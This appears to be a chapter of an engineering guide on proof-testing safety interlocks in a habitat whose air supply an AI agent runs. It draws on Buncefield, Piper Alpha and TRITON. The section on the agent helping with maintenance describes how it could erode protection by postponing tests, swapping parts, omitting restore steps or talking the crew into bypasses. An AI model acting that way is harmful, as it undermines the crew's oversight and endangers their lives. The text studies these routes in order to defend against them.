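The interlocks, override switches and limits on the agent may all work when the crew move in, but over the following years relays seize, dust collects on sensors and someone stacks boxes in front of an air duct. Engineers look for such hidden faults with proof tests, in which a person triggers a protective device and checks the result.

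### Testing the whole chain

The test button on a household smoke alarm usually checks the battery and the sounder but gives little evidence that smoke can reach the sensor. The cabin's carbon dioxide interlock has a longer chain of parts, from the sensor through a comparison circuit and a relay to the fan, the dampers and the absorbing bed. A good test applies gas at the sensor and checks for moving air and falling carbon dioxide at the other end.

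For the first part, a crew member can hold a small cup over the sensor and fill it from a bottle of test gas. The interlock should trip at 0.8 kPa of carbon dioxide, so the kit needs one mixture just above that level and one just below. In a cabin at 55 kPa, gas with 1.6 per cent carbon dioxide gives 0.88 kPa and should trip the relay, while 1.3 per cent gives 0.72 kPa and should not. On the ground, at 101 kPa, both mixtures would trip it. An engineer who used the same bottles before launch might mistakenly conclude that the threshold was wrong and change it.

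The gas test takes perhaps ten minutes, but it doesn't show whether cabin air still reaches the sensor. About once a year, the crew should also switch the scrubbers off through the agent's ordinary controls and wait for the interlock to trip, which should take about five hours. If it doesn't trip, the crew can end the test with the wall switch long before the air becomes dangerous.

Both tests matter because each finds faults that the other misses or finds late. Suppose the crew do the gas test every three months and it reveals 70 per cent of hidden failures. Only the full test, done every two years, reveals the rest. Applying the earlier test-interval formula to each share separately gives a PFD of about 0.007, slightly better than the 0.009 for one full test a year. If the crew never do the full test, the faults that only it can reveal accumulate, and the average PFD over 15 years is about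 0.041, even though the crew will have logged sixty successful gas tests.

More frequent testing also gives people more chances to leave something switched off. If this happens in 1 per cent of tests, and nobody notices until the next test, it adds 0.01 to the PFD however often they test. The total PFD is about 0.019 with yearly testing and 0.011 with monthly testing. Testing twelve times as often cuts the PFD by less than half, so the crew would do better to spend some of that time checking that everything is switched back on after each test.

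### The missing padlock at Buncefield

The petrol tank that overflowed at Buncefield in 2005 had an independent switch that should have closed the pipeline valves when the level rose too high. *Buncefield*, published in 2011 after the criminal trials by the Competent Authority (Britain's safety and environment regulators), explains why the switch did not close them.

The switch had a test lever that was horizontal in normal use. Raising it simulated a full tank. Lowering it was meant for testing switches that detect a nearly empty tank, and on this tank it disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the maker never explained this to the installer, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without it, the lever could stay in the lower position or fall into it after a periodic test. The lever also bypassed the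 floating lid that was supposed to trigger the switch, so a successful test didn't show that the lid would work.

The ordinary gauge had stuck 14 times in a little over three months, and nobody had found the cause. It stuck again at 3:05 am on 11 December, while the tank was filling, so its alarms never sounded. By 5:37 am petrol was spilling from the roof. More than 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded at about 6 am, injuring over 40 people. Nobody died, but it was a Sunday and the industrial estate next door was fairly quiet.

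The gauge kept sticking and the switch was often out of action, and each fault made staff depend more on the other device. In 2004 the site had kept using the same tank for almost three months after learning that its previous switch was not working. Another busy petrol tank had gone at least nine months without a working switch. The Competent Authority found that auditors missed all this because they checked whether a system was in place, not whether anybody used it or whether it worked.

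After the explosion, the maker added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal. A pin is better than a padlock because nobody has to remember it. The cabin's test cup could have a spring that pushes it off the sensor when the tester lets go. If a device can't restore itself, a second person should trigger it once more after the test to confirm that it works. A signed form is much weaker evidence, especially if whoever wrote the form didn't know what the padlock was for.

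### Testing what must not stop

Testing a must-work function may require stopping it, and the test may reveal that the backup has failed. The crew should therefore start the backup and feel its airflow before they stop the main unit. They should test one device at a time, with everybody awake and nobody in a closed compartment, and agree beforehand on a reading at which they will end the test.

| Device | How to test it | What protects people during the test |
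|---|---|---|
| Backup scrubber | Run it alone for two hours and watch the wall gauge | If it removes nothing, carbon dioxide rises by only about 0.2 kPa |
| Oxygen switch | Cover the cell with a cup of nitrogen and measure the flow from the tank | The narrow opening limits how fast oxygen can build up |
| Vent valve's three switches | Plug a lamp in where the valve was, order it open, and release each switch in turn | The valve has no power |
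| Fire-suppression gas | Plug a lamp in where the release was, trigger the detectors, and weigh the gas bottle | The release has no power |
| Ventilator | Attach a rubber test lung, block the outlet, then cut the power | No patient is connected |

If somebody leaves the lamp connected and forgets to reconnect the vent valve, the valve stays shut, which is safe for the people inside. The gas release looks similar in this table, but if somebody forgets to reconnect it, the next fire burns unchecked, so the gas release's plug needs an alarm that sounds until it is back in its socket.

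Staff have to test a ventilator with a rubber lung before they connect it to a patient. Once a patient depends on the machine, staff can test it properly only by moving the patient to another ventilator, with a breathing bag at the bedside during the change.

### Piper Alpha's fire pumps

People usually have a good reason to bypass a protective device. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, staff switched the fire pumps from automatic to manual whenever divers were in the water. The pumps sucked in seawater strongly enough to endanger anyone within about five metres of an inlet, and a diver had survived being drawn into one a few years earlier. Macleod and Richardson (2018), in *Piper Alpha*, write that diving was so routine that the pumps stayed on manual most of the time.

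An explosion set the platform on fire on 6 July 1988. Somebody had to reach the pumps to start them, but smoke and flames made that impossible. The heat burst one gas pipeline after another. Of the 226 people aboard, 165 died, along with two rescuers.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Lord Cullen's official inquiry, records that a 1983 audit had warned the company about the pumps and recommended ending the practice. Cullen found that the practice was unique to Piper Alpha, according to Vielvoye (1990). Other platforms switched off automatic starting for the same reason, but only while divers were working close to the inlets, which was fairly rare.

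The pumps might not have saved the platform. Macleod and Richardson think that water could have cooled the pipelines and at least delayed the first rupture, but they note that the explosion may have damaged the water main. About half the sprinkler heads in the worst-hit area were also blocked. People had known of the problem since 1984, and a test in May, two months before the fire, had revealed the extent of the blockage, but the repairs were behind schedule.

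The first explosion probably happened because workers had taken a relief valve off a spare pump for maintenance and fitted a loose cover in its place. The valve and the pump had separate work permits, with no reference to each other. When the running pump failed that evening, the night shift apparently started the spare without knowing its valve was missing. The suspended permits were in the safety office, filed by trade rather than location, so even a careful search for the pump's paperwork might have missed the valve's permit.

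### Permits, clocks and keys

A bypass permit should name the device, the reason, the person responsible and the temporary protection, and state when the bypass ends. In the cabin it should hang on the equipment, where anyone about to start a pump or fan will see it. Cullen also wanted every permit system to include locks and tags on the valves that isolate equipment.

The time limit matters because bypassing the interlock for one day a year adds about 0.003 to its average PFD for the year, and a week adds 0.019, twice the 0.009 that comes from all its hidden failures. If the owner allows bypasses to add no more than a tenth to that 0.009, the crew can bypass the interlock for less than eight hours a year. They may need little of that time for work on the sensor, because unplugging it releases the relay and starts the fan, and the only drawback is some noise.

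Work on the fan is harder to arrange because a clockwork timer that ended the bypass by restarting the fan could injure someone whose fingers were in the blades. The problem is similar to the one with the divers. The timer should instead sound an alarm and leave the fan off. The worker's own padlock keeps the power disconnected, and the backup scrubber cleans the air until the job is done.

The bypass switches for the main scrubber and the backup can share one key. If the key stays trapped in a switch while that switch is in the bypass position, nobody can bypass both scrubbers at once, provided there is no second copy of the key. An empty key hook by the hatch also shows that something is out of service. This arrangement costs almost nothing and needs no software.

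In 2017 attackers targeted the programmable safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Staff had left the key switches on some of the controllers in the "program" position, which allows changes. The attackers could alter only those controllers, E&E News reports. Errors in the attackers' software then led the controllers to shut the plant down safely, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Better-written software might have left the plant unprotected without staff noticing.

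The plant had shut down earlier, in June. The manufacturer's specialists tested the controller that had tripped and took it back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual, and the plant restarted. Investigators discovered the attack only after a second shutdown in August. The unexplained trip in June had been a warning, like the Therac-20's blown fuses. A crew should treat an unexplained trip as an unresolved fault, even if every later test is normal.

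The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's advice that operators should never leave a controller in the program position, should have an alarm for when one is, and should remove the key and lock it away. The FBI also recommends a formal procedure for changing the key's position and regular audits of the keys. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) recommends relief valves and relay logic as further layers of protection, and suggests that people watch the plant and stand ready to shut it down by hand while its safety system is impaired.

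All of this advice applies to a habitat with a programmable safety controller. The habitat's designer should also make sure that the key physically breaks the circuit that carries new programs. If the controller's software only reads the key's position, the key is a sensor, like the Therac-25's microswitches.

### When the agent helps with maintenance

The cabin's risk calculation depends on the agent being unable to reach the interlock, the backup's battery or the wall gauge. But the crew can reach all three, and the agent can ask them to do so. If the agent plans the crew's maintenance work, it can use them to affect every device that the designer separated from it.

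An agent in charge of the calendar can postpone a test without any bad motive. A fan test is noisy, and an agent told to protect the crew's sleep will have a reason to put it off every week. An agent that orders parts can buy a newer carbon dioxide sensor with a processor inside, or a relay rated for the wrong voltage, like Apollo 13's thermostat switches. If it writes the procedures, it can leave out the step that puts the device back in service. If it requests bypasses, each request may be well argued and most may be justified, so the crew will get used to approving them.

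Excluding the agent from maintenance would also be a mistake. At Buncefield, supervisors recorded only some of the gauge's failures, and the operations manager didn't know how often it had stuck. An agent with access to the readings would probably have noticed the pattern within weeks. At Piper Alpha, an agent that could read both permits might have pointed out that they concerned the same pump. The agent can do this work without being able to approve anything.

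| Task | What the agent may do | What people should keep | Cost to a crew of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test dates | Send reminders and bring tests forward | Any postponement | Some tests fall on bad days |
| Spare parts | Track stock and order ordinary parts | Checking protective parts against a printed list and testing them before use | About an hour for each part, and no quick substitutes |
| Procedures | Point out errors and suggest wording | Approving and printing the text | Waiting for an engineer on the ground |
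| Bypasses | Report a fault and warn of conflicting jobs | Requesting, approving and ending the bypass | A second person has to be awake |
| Test results | Read and analyse them | Taking the readings and writing the record | Some copying by hand |
| Trips | Suggest causes | Closing the investigation and resetting the device | A noisy fan until somebody has looked into it |
| Changes to the agent | Nothing | Deciding whether and when to install them | Weeks or months with an older model |

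The ban on the agent requesting bypasses is the most debatable restriction. The agent may be the first to see that a bearing is failing, and the ban slows the repair. But the agent can still report the bearing and leave a person to decide whether the repair needs a bypass. That person may find a way to do the job without one.

The total workload should be tolerable. If the cabin has 15 protective devices and two people spend 45 minutes testing each one twice a year, testing takes 45 person-hours a year, or less than an hour a week for the whole crew. The two-person rule may be harder to follow. One of the four may be ill, two may be outside, and friends who have shared a small cabin for months tend to sign each other's forms without checking the work. An engineer on the ground can act as the second person by video, provided the video doesn't pass through anything the agent controls. A person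 living alone on a home ventilator has no second person for most of the day, so that equipment has to restore itself after a test.

### The evidence an assessor should demand

An assessor has to judge the protection without having lived with it. Piper Alpha passed through official inspections in June 1987 and June 1988, the second only weeks before the fire. Cullen called them "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". An assessor can avoid the same mistake by choosing devices at random and asking the crew to trip them on the spot. The owner should also supply the following:

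- Drawings that show every part the agent's equipment shares with the protection, including power, cooling and cable routes. The assessor should follow a few of the cables by hand and compare the agent's actual permissions with the list on paper.
- Records of trip tests with the AI connected and hostile, both with all the hardware working and with each item disabled in turn.
- Times from override drills, with the slowest person's result for each control and the conditions on the day.
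- The log of bypasses and proof tests, with start and finish times, the people involved, the faults found and the dates of repair.
- A review for every change to the model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions, signed before the change took effect.

For the hostile test, the tester can replace the agent with a short program that has the same permissions and sends every available command in random order, as fast as the network allows. This is more reliable than asking a language model to misbehave, because the model may refuse or recognise the test. The first runs should have nobody inside. A cylinder releasing 173 grams of carbon dioxide an hour can simulate the breathing of four people, and a heater can simulate their body heat. The protection passes if the air stays survivable in every run. Each run has to last well beyond the five hours the interlock takes to trip, so a cabin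 with 30 items of hardware might need a month of testing.

Testing with random commands won't show whether the agent can persuade people to switch off an interlock. A separate exercise should send the crew a plausible message under the agent's name asking them to do so. If anyone turns the bypass key without a permit, the bypass procedure has failed.

Drills tend to lapse when nothing happens. Piper Alpha's crew were supposed to hold an evacuation drill every week, but the records for one six-month period show only 13, and nobody had held a full shutdown drill in the three years before the fire. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* advises energy companies to test manual controls regularly so that they can keep critical functions going if they have to disconnect their networks. The cabin's crew should sometimes disconnect the agent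 for a whole day and rely on the fallback controller.

A log that shows no failed tests and no bypasses may be incomplete. Fifteen devices with 2 hidden failures per million hours each would produce about one failure every four years, so several years of successful tests are plausible. It is much less plausible that nobody used a bypass in that time if the crew replaced a fan, which would normally require one. Managers at Piper Alpha heard of no problems with the permit system and assumed it was working. A simple hour meter on each bypass switch gives the assessor a record to compare with the paperwork.

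The review after a model change can be fairly short if the designer has kept the agent away from the protection. Nobody has to repeat the gas test, for example. The reviewer should check whether the new model has additional tools or permissions, repeat part of the hostile test if it does, and watch how the model reports alarms and advises on maintenance. The contract has to prohibit the supplier from changing the model remotely without notice. There is a strong practical reason not to base the safety case on the model's good behaviour, because the old evidence would no longer apply after a model change and the whole assessment would have to start again.

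### What the law requires

As of December 2026, no EU rule in force specifies how to protect people from an AI agent that controls their air supply. Suppliers of general-purpose models already have duties under the EU's AI Act, but these apply to the model and not to the valves a customer connects to it.

On 20 January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive that doesn't deal with machine learning. Control systems with "self-evolving" behaviour will have to keep a machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. An outside body will have to assess safety components that use self-evolving machine learning. But a language model whose training has finished may not count as self-evolving, and an agent that only runs the ordinary ventilation may not count as a safety component. The regulation excludes seagoing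 vessels, and therefore submarines.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not of breathable air. The later date applies to AI in products that certain other EU safety laws cover.

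Once these duties apply, a person must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. This suits a robot arm better than a scrubber fan, which has to keep running. The Act doesn't say what a safe state is for functions like the fan's, or whether the button may depend on the same computer as the AI. It requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the maker planned for in the first assessment don't count as substantial.

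Technical standards don't yet fill the gap. KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a 2022 article from a German commission on workplace safety standards, found no usable guidance on AI in IEC 61508, and none planned for the revision then under way. ISO/IEC TR 5469 has since been published, but only as guidance. An assessor should check whether ISO and IEC have published its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still a draft in April 2026. Even then, it would bind an owner only if a law or contract required it. IEC 61511 already calls for written proof-test procedures and for other protection during a bypass. It is a sound basis for a habitat's contract, but the owner would have to add the hostile test, the limits on the agent's role in maintenance and the review of each new model.
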